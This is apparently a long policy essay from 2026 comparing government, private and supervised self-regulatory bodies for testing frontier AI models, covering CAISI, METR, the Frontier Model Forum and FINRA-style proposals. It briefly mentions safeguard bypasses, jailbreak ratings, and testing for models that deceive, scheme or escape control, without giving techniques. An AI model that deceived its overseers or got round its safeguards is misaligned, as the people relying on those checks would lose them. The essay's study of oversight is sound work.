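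On 12 June the government went well beyond voluntary testing. Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend exports of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, launched three days earlier, and to stop foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026).

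By Anthropic's account, the government believed that users could bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable from finding software flaws for attackers. The company replied that the method it had been shown found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that government should be able to block an unsafe model, but wanted a legal process with clear rules and technical evidence. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a personal blog post, reports that Fable returned in July, with the government involved.

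The two sides disagreed partly about a fact that a benchmark could have helped to settle. A tester could have had Fable, with its safeguard bypassed, and several other public models search the same software, then compared what they found. If anyone in government ran such a comparison, the public didn't see it. The episode also changed what "voluntary" meant. The order had ruled out using its own provisions as a licensing scheme, but the government still had export controls. A developer deciding whether to volunteer a model now had to consider how officials might use the results.

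The White House finished the testing framework by its August deadline, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had broken into other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, sued for the records and received 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) was surprised by how quickly the government answered but thought the pages revealed the policy only "very partly".

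In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. Six developers joined, and *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that the administration might let them form a self-regulatory body. CAISI meanwhile moved closer to the president. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to two White House officials. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

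### What a government can do that others can't

The UK institute's hacking evaluations are good evidence of what a well-equipped state tester can do. The GPT-5.5 evaluation that Digital Watch summarised combined benchmarks, checks of the model's safeguards and trials in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a tester can safely let an AI system attack. Unlike a set of separate puzzles, a cyber range lets the tester see whether a model can carry out a many-step attack from start to finish.

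Success in a simulation doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company. But by publishing the results, the institute gave the public a measure of the model's hacking ability that didn't come from OpenAI.

It is less clear that the tester had to be part of government. In a tribute quoted on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* page, the institute credits a private contractor with designing and building the cyber ranges behind its research on multi-step attacks. A private body with the same money and access might have run the same tests. The argument for government ownership therefore has to rest on advantages that a private tester would find harder to copy.

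The clearest of these is classified knowledge. Intelligence agencies know which weaknesses foreign services exploit and what attackers have tried, and a test writer without that knowledge may test for outdated threats. TRAINS brings in specialists from the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. Weapons experts can also help write tests that would be dangerous to publish. The drawback is that details of many companies' models end up in federal systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this would make those systems attractive to spies.

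Private bodies also can't easily match a government's power to compel companies to take part. According to the same report, a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer declines to join. The company with the most to hide has the most reason to decline. Only a state can close that gap by law, as the EU has. But a state can also compel access for a private tester, and the AI Act already lets the Commission appoint outside experts. The need for compulsion is therefore a stronger argument for a legal duty to give access than for a government laboratory.

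A government office also doesn't need developers as customers, so it won't lose revenue by giving a model a bad result. This removes the pressure behind the race to the bottom that Gruetzemacher and colleagues feared among competing evaluators. But a government office does have political and strategic interests. CAISI, for example, has a duty to promote American standards abroad.

Public accountability has worked to some extent even in the United States. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish its research where possible. His letter argued that open findings help American researchers and steer businesses away from unsafe Chinese models (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). By August, others in Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. Protect Democracy used a freedom-of-information law that generally doesn't apply to private organisations.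 These efforts didn't get the framework published, but a private tester could have ignored them.

### Staff and annual budgets

Developers can pay specialists far more than the civil service can, and CAISI has had trouble keeping even a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's head, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Other staff have also left.

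The UK institute shows that a government can recruit a sizeable technical team if it is willing to pay, and can hire contractors for some skills. The United States can also draw on experts at its federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which work mainly for government agencies. This helps little if officials keep replacing the people in charge, because developers and recruits need to know whom they will be dealing with next year.

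A related weakness is that Congress decides CAISI's funding every year. The June order created a large new testing programme, but the Congressional Research Service noted that it relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will have. Testers have to build realistic networks and keep people who can interpret the results, both of which are hard to start and stop with each budget.

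By August, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. This suggests that at least part of the industry would accept testing by a competent government office. OpenAI may also have self-interested reasons, since one federal tester could be easier to deal with than the 14 state frameworks that Enterprise DNA counts. Its support would be more reassuring if the money came with a duty to publish unfavourable results.

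DeepLearning.AI's article raises a different objection, that good benchmarks should come from the free market and that compulsory government tests would slow American companies down. Delay is a smaller worry under the June order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, argued that cutting the review to 30 days would let companies take part without postponing releases, and he expected the review to cover only models with a marked jump in hacking ability. The market has produced most of the benchmarks that CAISI uses. To assess the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI combined nine public benchmarks with one of its own.

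### Secrecy

Some secrecy is necessary, because a published test of hacking ability might help attackers, and developers could train their models on its questions. The August framework goes further by also hiding how officials choose models, what they measure, and what happens after a bad result. Publishing this information wouldn't help anyone cheat on a particular task, and without it outsiders can't tell whether the government treats companies equally.

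The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check for mistakes. It proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres to assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The centres have secure facilities and take no money from developers. But they depend on the agencies whose work they would be checking, so they would be better at finding technical errors than at resisting political pressure.

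The UK institute's reports show that a government can withhold dangerous details and still tell the public how capable a model is. The extent of American secrecy is therefore more a choice by the current administration than a consequence of government ownership, though government ownership made it possible to impose that choice on CAISI by order.

### Political control

The White House has a reasonable argument for directing CAISI more closely. Its officials have to respond if a model threatens national security, and one told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department was the reason for moving the centre's leaders. Some people outside government also expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

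Critics worry that political staff will soften or suppress CAISI's findings to please the industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) also points to weakened agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI result, but so little is published that there would be no way to tell, and companies can't be sure whether a restriction reflects a test score or a quarrel with the president.

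Congress has often tried to protect an agency from this kind of pressure by putting it under a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming any such cause. That September, the Court put the protection in doubt by letting the dismissal take effect while it considered the case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. After that, anyone designing a federal testing commission could not rely on such a clause to keep a president from replacing its members.

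CAISI never had that protection, so the case matters more to proposals for making it independent than to CAISI as it stands. The UK institute doesn't have it either, and a minister could probably stop its reports much as the White House stopped CAISI's. Congress could still write into law what CAISI must test and when it must publish. A president who controlled the staff could obstruct such a law, but would have to do so openly, and courts and legislators could enforce the specific duties it placed on CAISI.

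## A private testing body

The White House can't order a private tester to pause its public reports, as it could with CAISI. But a private tester has to find its own money and models to test, and developers are an obvious source of both. How much that matters depends largely on who controls the body. Outsiders run METR and the ARC Prize Foundation. At MLCommons, developers share control with chipmakers and other companies. The largest developers run the Frontier Model Forum, and three of them are planning another body of their own, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

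### Testers that developers don't control

METR is an American charity that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks and studies whether they could escape their developers' control. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by the researcher Paul Christiano, and became independent in December 2023. Philanthropists pay for most of its work. In 2024 it raised about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a donor programme run by the conference organiser TED.

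Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that METR has said it takes no funding from the leading developers. It has accepted free use of their models and computing credits. These have some value, but METR couldn't test an unreleased model without the developer's help anyway. Under this rule, METR loses no income when it publishes a harsh report. The developer could still deny it access next time, and some of METR's most useful work depends on access. For example, its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic drew on data that only Anthropic had.

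Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023 as a non-profit project, specialises in testing whether models deceive their users. It has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. In 2025 it also worked with OpenAI on a training method meant to make models scheme less. That research was useful, but it means Apollo may later have to judge models it helped improve, a situation familiar to financial auditors.

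The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, has a narrower job. It runs the later versions of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, the benchmark that Frazier suggested building on. It is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center. François Chollet, who invented the benchmark, and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a contest around it in 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. The foundation keeps some puzzles hidden and uses them to verify the scores of developers' models. Developers want to publicize good verified scores, which gives the foundation some bargaining power. A tester looking for dangerous abilities has less, because developers can seldom advertise the results.

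None of these groups needs a developer's vote to publish a finding. But they are small, they choose their own subjects, and nobody has to act on their results. Unless their donors coordinate, the groups duplicate each other's work and leave gaps, the problems that Gruetzemacher and colleagues described in 2023.

### Ratings for parents

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit best known for telling parents which films and games suit children, has set up a testing body, the Youth AI Safety Institute, that resembles the car-rating programmes more closely. According to Duffy in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools*, the institute will try to provoke popular AI products into unsafe behaviour, publish guides for families, and write benchmarks that developers can use on their own products. Common Sense Media already rated AI tools on a scale from "minimal risk"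 to "unacceptable".

The institute starts with $20 million a year, twice CAISI's budget. The money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic, Pinterest, the Walton Family Foundation, the Goldman Sachs banker Gene Sykes and other philanthropists. According to Common Sense Media, funders have no say in the institute's operation or research. Its advisers include a former head of AI strategy at Apple, a Stanford computer scientist and a paediatrician who studies how technology affects children.

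Common Sense Media can test many of these products without asking the developers for permission, because parents and children can already use them. This gives it some of the freedom that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gets from buying cars at dealers. Its head, James Steyer, hopes that ratings will start a "race to the top". That is plausible where parents or schools choose between chatbots. Ratings would do little about a danger that customers don't notice, or about a model that a developer uses only inside the company.

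### MLCommons, where companies share control

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software that engineers from companies and universities started in 2018. Companies pay to become members, while academics and individual researchers can take part in the technical work for free. Working groups write and maintain the benchmarks. They try to reach consensus, and member organisations can vote if they don't.

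In MLPerf, companies run the tests on their own machines and submit the results along with their code. Other companies in the same round inspect the submissions and can object before MLCommons publishes anything. Rival engineers know where to look for tricks, and they gain if a competitor's inflated score comes down. The results are therefore fairly trustworthy, even though the tested companies do nearly all the work.

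The same arrangement may not work as well for safety. Chipmakers watch one another closely because they compete on speed. But AI developers might all prefer an easier safety test, and then none of them would have a reason to complain. Competitors who review one another's results are good at catching a company that breaks the rules, but much worse at challenging rules that suit them all.

This matters more as MLCommons moves into safety. Its AILuminate benchmark measures how often chatbots give harmful answers to a set of prompts, some of which MLCommons hides from developers. In 2026 MLCommons announced the AILuminate Global Assurance Program, whose backers include Google, Microsoft, the chipmaker Qualcomm and the accounting firm KPMG. The programme is meant to supply measurements for showing that a particular model's risks are acceptable, which existing management standards lack. ISO/IEC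 42001, for example, sets out the procedures a company should have for managing AI but provides no such measurements.

Developers will be able to run private benchmarks on a model before releasing it, first as practice and then as an official test with verified results. MLCommons plans to turn the results into a risk label that a buyer without technical training can understand. It also wants partners to adapt the tests to other languages, regions and industries.

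MLCommons is encouraging organisations to consult its benchmarks and labels when they choose AI suppliers, so a developer might need a good label to win business even though no law requires one. The practice tests will help developers find and fix faults, but they may also encourage narrow improvements, like those automakers made when they strengthened only the driver's side of their cars.

The announcement doesn't settle who will decide how much harmful output is acceptable for each label. Google and Microsoft both build models that could receive a label, and KPMG may hope to sell assurance work based on the results. Their engineers can help write and check the tests without doing much damage. Letting these companies set the pass mark is riskier, because a mark that was too lenient would favour every supplier at once, and buyers would see only the finished label.

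Open membership doesn't guarantee equal influence. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* announces that the company helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. The foundation is hosted by the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses many shared software projects. OpenAI also lists eight other standards efforts and industry groups it takes part in. A large developer can afford to send qualified people to all of these groups' meetings. A university or consumer group usually can't, so it may be a member and still miss the discussion in which a working group effectively makes the decision.

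### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum is a non-profit that its members fund and govern. It mostly writes guidance and helps members exchange information about threats, and doesn't rank their models for the public.

A recent Frontier Model Forum project comes closer to testing. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a way to rate jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The rating combines how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The Forum wants companies to fix the most dangerous jailbreaks first and to stop giving the same jailbreak different ratings.

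A shared scale like this would have helped Anthropic and the US government in June, when they disagreed about how serious a bypass of Fable's safeguard was. It wouldn't have settled whether to withdraw the model, but it would have required both sides to state which part of the risk they disagreed about.

The scale comes from companies whose own models will be rated on it, and a lenient scale would let them postpone expensive repairs. The Forum has published the method and is taking comments until 21 December 2026. It also plans to check whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether higher ratings correspond to greater risk. These are the right checks, but outsiders would need to repeat them before the ratings could be strong evidence in a dispute with a regulator.

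The Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and add what it considers relevant. Its members are the companies, and everyone else sends in comments, which is the reverse of Euro NCAP's arrangement. This is acceptable for a technical guide that companies use to organise repairs, but it would be a poor way to write a test that decides whether their products are safe enough to release.

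### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the organisation would need highly skilled staff and a lot of computing power.

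Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. OpenAI was already preparing for this possibility on 9 September, when its head of global affairs, Lehane, promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support" (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane added that such standards should complement mandatory federal rules, not replace them.

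News of the three companies' talks came out a few days later. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, also reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

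The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's summary of the reports, the Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), an AI-generated summary on a Chinese financial news site, adds that the Authority would turn developers' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards of practice. According to the same summary, the working group was still discussing whether the Authority should test models itself, which would overlap with CAISI's work. The AI-generated summary is weak evidence, but it fits the other reports.

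As of September, the founders had not set out what the Authority could do to a company that broke its standards. They had considered several well-known people for chief executive but had not announced one. According to the Chinese summary, they had approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June 2026. A former White House adviser might help the Authority win official recognition, but would also make it look closer to politics.

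Certifying auditors may be the most important of the planned functions, because whoever approves the auditors has some control over every audit they carry out. If three developers can remove an auditor from the approved list, auditors will know that they could lose more than one client over a severe report. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had warned against letting developers gain too much power in a body that certifies evaluators, and nothing reported so far shows how the Authority would deal with that problem.

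The White House has since created more work for such auditors. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed its "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", the voluntary pact in which Trump had asked for self-policing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the pact focuses on internal controls and independent audits. If the Authority launches as planned, three of the signatories could decide who is qualified to audit their compliance.

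Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The companies disagree about how to do that. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on other outlets' reporting, says Zuckerberg pitched the accord to Trump and drafted it after reportedly opposing the standards body. Meta may prefer promises that each company carries out itself to a standards body that its competitors founded.

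### What private bodies can do more easily

The history of crash testing suggests that private bodies can usually change their tests faster than government ones. AI benchmarks go out of date much more quickly than crash tests, so this advantage is probably greater for AI. But consortium committees can be slow too, and MLCommons has to get many companies' support for each decision.

Pay is another advantage of a private body, though mainly of a well-funded one. An organisation funded by the largest developers could offer salaries that a charity can't. Hassabis argues for industry money because talent and computing power are expensive. He is right about the cost, and it is a reason to collect money from developers, but they could fund the organisation without running it.

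Private groups can also recruit developers' employees, who know how models fail and how a company might present a weak result. Government testers do this too, but private groups can hire across borders more easily and don't lose their director when a minister changes course. Their staff can test American and Chinese models without representing either country. An institute with a duty to promote national industry, such as CAISI, will find it harder to persuade a foreign government that it is neutral.

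Events in 2026 made distance from party politics the most attractive advantage of a private body. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing in place of a regulator that the White House controls. A private body protects its reports from a direct order, but it doesn't escape politics completely. Officials can still decide whose results they will use, and companies lobby them about it, as Zuckerberg reportedly did.

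Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation of AI can be effective, but only if companies work with the government and others outside the industry. That seems right for dangers such as hacking, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified.

### Access and members who can leave

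If a developer refuses to share an unreleased model, a private tester can only wait for the release and buy access like any customer. By then it will be too late to prevent harm from the release, and the tester still won't see a version without safeguards or a system the company keeps for internal use. Developers may also cooperate more slowly with a tester that has a harsh reputation, even if none refuses outright.

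Voluntary membership has a similar weakness, because a company can join one scheme and stay out of another. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Frontier Model Forum, but Stan reported that they attended the White House event in September and did not sign the pact. This doesn't show that they are less careful than the companies that signed. A member of the planned Authority that received a bad result could presumably resign, unless leaving meant losing customers or legal protection.

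The threat that a large developer will leave affects the body's rules even if none does. A body that needs the largest developers for both money and legitimacy will hesitate to adopt a rule that one of them can't accept. Outsiders might then take its full membership and steady cooperation as signs of success, when its standards are only as strict as the most reluctant large member will tolerate.

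Customers and the law can supply some of the missing pressure. A hospital could refuse to buy a model that hasn't been independently tested, and an insurer could charge more to cover its use. Illinois already requires large developers to hire an independent auditor. According to Lehane, OpenAI supported two similar California bills in September. SB 813 would create a process for designating organisations as qualified to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence. Under such laws, a private organisation could do the technical work while the state, rather than the developers, decided who was qualified.

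### Who counts as independent

By September 2026, companies and officials were looking for outside evaluators they could trust. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety and benchmarking groups too close to the leading developers. Critics also attacked evaluators, including people at METR, for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has directed a lot of money and talent toward work on the dangers of AI.

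One dispute concerned METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lead outside investigator is married to Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Critics could also point to an Anthropic employee who had recently moved to METR. AI companies and safety officials defended such moves, saying that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

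A marriage to a board member is an ordinary conflict of interest. The spokesperson's answer addresses the most serious version, but people often discuss a board seat for some time before taking it, so the timing doesn't remove every doubt. Disclosing the relationship and keeping the investigator off OpenAI cases would do more to remove doubt. An employee's move from Anthropic is less worrying if the person has given up any shares and does no work on Anthropic's models for a while.

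Sympathy with effective altruism would probably make an evaluator too ready to find danger, which is the opposite of the bias people fear in an evaluator who depends on a developer's money. This bias is also easier to correct, because a developer has the knowledge and the motive to challenge an exaggerated finding, while nobody involved has much reason to challenge one that is too mild. The best protection against both biases is to publish enough of the method for a hostile expert to check it.

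Evaluators from outside the AI safety community have interests of their own. Booz Allen, an American defence and technology contractor, sells evaluations of AI systems. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure, for instance, how often a model introduces weaknesses into software. The criticism is fair, but Booz Allen could gain business from it. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models. They would look hard for faults in their competitors' models, as companies do in MLPerf, but few would want to show a direct competitor an unreleased model.

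A testing body would struggle to find staff who know the field but have no ties to anyone in it. Excluding everyone with such ties would rule out many of the people best able to notice a misleading result. It would be more practical to check whether someone stands to gain from a particular finding and, if so, whether the body has removed that person from the decision.

### Antitrust

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Cohere competes with the companies planning the Authority, so it has an interest in the complaint. But American courts have dealt with real cases of this kind.

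In two Supreme Court cases, competitors had used safety standards against a rival. In 1982 the Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable under antitrust law. A volunteer on one of its committees, who worked for a maker of boiler safety devices, had helped produce an interpretation of the society's code that made a rival's device look unsafe. In 1988 the Court ruled against Allied Tube & Conduit, which made steel pipes for electrical wiring. Allied and other steel companies had recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote down a proposal to approve plastic pipes.

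The cases don't make joint safety work illegal. For example, an agreement among developers on how to report hacking scores would be fairly safe legally, since each could still build and sell what it liked. The legal risk grows if a standard costs the largest developers little to meet but keeps smaller ones out. Lehane wants federal requirements to cover only the few companies building the most capable systems. Applying the same limit to the Authority's standards would reduce this risk.

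Lehane also called for shared standards on "when development should slow or stop". These are harder to reconcile with antitrust law, because three leading competitors that agreed to delay their products would be restricting supply, and a sincere concern for safety might not be a defence. The developers may therefore face the most legal risk where a joint rule would do most to stop them from racing one another.

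A federal law from 2004 gives standards organisations some protection in antitrust cases. If they notify the authorities of their work, courts must weigh its benefits against the harm to competition, and a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than triple. But the organisation has to use open procedures that balance different interests, and the protection doesn't extend to the companies taking part. A body that three developers controlled might have trouble qualifying unless it gave outsiders a real share in its decisions. Government oversight of its rules could reduce the legal risk further, but the founders had dropped that part of the plan by late September.

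## A private body under government supervision

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight of their organisation, which would have made it a supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO). An SRO is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, under a government supervisor that approves or overrides its decisions. Congress has used this model for brokers, futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the model's main features: companies have to join, the industry funds the body, and the supervisor can direct or veto what it does.

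### How FINRA works

Most of the AI proposals take FINRA as their model. It regulates American broker-dealers, the firms that trade shares and bonds for customers or for themselves. Its supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. The system works roughly like this:

1. Firms join. Most broker-dealers can't do business without belonging to FINRA, which has more than 3,200 member firms, according to Cook, its chief executive.
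2. Members pay fees, so FINRA doesn't depend on Congress for a yearly budget.
3. FINRA drafts rules and submits them to the SEC for approval. The SEC can also add to an SRO's rules or strike parts out, though it rarely does.
4. FINRA's staff examine member firms and investigate suspected violations.
5. If a firm contests a charge, FINRA's own hearing officers decide the case. FINRA can fine a firm or expel it.
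6. A firm that loses can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

The fifth step is unusual. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Exploring the Dynamics of Regulatory Adjudication* names only four self-regulatory bodies that judge cases on behalf of federal agencies. The 48 national securities exchanges can write and enforce rules but can't judge cases this way.

FINRA believes that a self-regulatory organization (SRO) should regulate differently from a government agency. After a review of its enforcement work in June 2026, FINRA (2026) endorsed an approach that draws on the industry's expertise and feedback and helps members serve investors better. This approach may produce more practical rules, but it also shows why critics worry about a regulator so close to its members.

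FINRA has far more power than any of the crash-testing bodies, because it can put a firm out of business. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety can only embarrass an automaker.

### Google's plan

Thomas proposed an AI version in April 2026, in *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, published by Lawfare, a website on law and national security. The article pointed out that the Frontier Model Forum already coordinated risk management among most of the leading developers, but lacked legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

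Google adopted the idea in June in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), which calls the body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. At first, a model would count as frontier if it was trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. NIST or the FARO would soon replace that threshold with one based on what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack or give expert-level help with a biological weapon.

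The FARO would at first mostly oversee checks on procedures. Each developer would publish its own safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it had followed the framework. Before releasing a substantially new model, the developer would also have to attest to the FARO that it had complied. Audits of the models themselves would begin once the FARO had adopted common standards. Until then, a company could pass its audit by following a weak framework.

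Google also wants to protect developers during audits. Auditors would work from a predefined set of documents, companies could respond to problems before the report became final, and only the FARO would receive the final report. These precautions are understandable because a report might describe security flaws or trade secrets. But together they mean the public would have little to rely on beyond the developer's word and the FARO's reputation. A short public summary of each audit would help without revealing much sensitive information.

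Tech Policy Press objected that Google was helping to define what counts as an AI problem as well as recommending rules. The FARO would cover the most capable models, and mainly threats to national security and public safety. Google would leave chatbots' effects on children, jobs and privacy to existing laws, with some changes to them. Those subjects need different expertise, but parents would learn much less from a benchmarking body with the remit Google proposes than they do from Common Sense Media's ratings.

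### Hassabis's essay and the Bessent proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, Hassabis put testing first. Developers would voluntarily give the new body their models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangers such as hacking and biological threats, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. A model's benchmark scores would determine whether it counted as frontier, so less capable models built by startups and universities would be exempt.

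Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger is serious enough.

Hassabis would have the body consult developers on the first tests and "eventually" write held-out tests without them, but he expects that compulsory testing could follow "quickly" once the protocol works. If testing became compulsory before the held-out tests were written, developers would have helped write the tests that decided whether they could sell their products. Hassabis also doesn't specify who would judge whether the tests were good enough to be required by law. It would be safer to require independent held-out tests before anyone could use the results to block a release.

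Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called the essay's plan thoughtful. Even David Sacks, who has generally opposed anything like licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation.

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar proposal. The story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), describes an independent regulator that would vet models with industry input. According to PYMNTS's *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (2026), the idea followed complaints about the government's recent curbs on new models, including the order that shut down Fable.

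Accounts differ on who would supervise the body. Thomas, citing Bloomberg, names the SEC, while Gadinis writes that the body would report to a Treasury official. The SEC has long experience of supervising private regulators, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to evaluate a model for hacking or biological threats.

### Thomas's detailed design

Thomas's July article specifies much of what the other proposals leave open. Membership would be compulsory for any developer with a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, including startups. The supervisor would update the threshold, because established companies would be tempted to set it in their own favor. It could also designate a company that had clearly arranged its business to avoid membership.

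The supervisor would be a new agency built from part of CAISI, still in the Commerce Department but outside NIST. It would take over CAISI's model evaluations and coordination with other agencies, while CAISI's work on standards and foreign models would remain at NIST. Thomas prefers this to building an agency from nothing, which could take years, or using an existing agency without technical knowledge.

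Technical staff at the SRO would draft rules, with help from engineers on loan from developers. The SRO's board, which would have a majority of independent members, would approve the drafts and send them to the supervisor. To keep the SRO from writing one undemanding set of rules and stopping there, the supervisor could request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline. If the SRO's response was inadequate, the supervisor could impose its own rule.

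Separate staff would examine how developers select data, train models and monitor them after release. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before use, even if they were only for the developer's internal use. The SRO would try to settle disputes by getting the developer to fix the problem. If that failed, the case could go to a formal hearing, then to the SRO's board, the supervisor and finally a federal court. The SRO could order extra tests or closer monitoring, and the supervisor would handle large fines and suspensions.

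Foreign developers would have to meet the rules without voting on them. An American cloud company could offer a foreign model only if the SRO had certified that version. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, need a different arrangement because their developers may have no reason to cooperate. The supervisor would test them at public expense and keep a list of cleared models. A company deploying one would have to attest that it hadn't weakened the model's safeguards.

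Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still get hold of a banned model. The scheme would work better with businesses, which account for most use and have more to lose from a false statement. A criminal group running a downloaded model on its own computers would be largely out of reach under this or any of the other plans.

| | Google | Hassabis | Bessent proposal, as reported | Thomas |
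|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members or covered developers | Developers of frontier models | Developers whose models reach benchmark thresholds | Developers of top models | Developers above a training threshold, later a capability test |
| First stage | Yearly audits of procedures | Voluntary tests up to 30 days before release | Unpublished | A voluntary body until Congress acts |
| Later stage | Audits of models against common standards | Compulsory tests for US release | Unpublished | Compulsory evaluations, including for internal use |
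| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, among others | A federal agency, not named | The SEC or a Treasury official | An agency built from part of CAISI |
| Foreign models | Mutual recognition between governments | The same tests as for American models | Unpublished | Certification before American companies can offer them |

### Why the federal version stalled

Trump administration officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organization for companies making the most advanced models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The draft didn't win enough support inside the administration, and the article doesn't identify who opposed it.

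The White House had been split earlier in the year. Tech Policy Press reported that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, saw Anthropic's Mythos model as a national security emergency. Sacks and allies in venture capital worried more about burdening American companies, and Sacks feared that voluntary reviews might become compulsory. Hassabis's plan is designed to make them compulsory, but Sacks spoke well of it in July, so the earlier dispute doesn't explain the later failure by itself.

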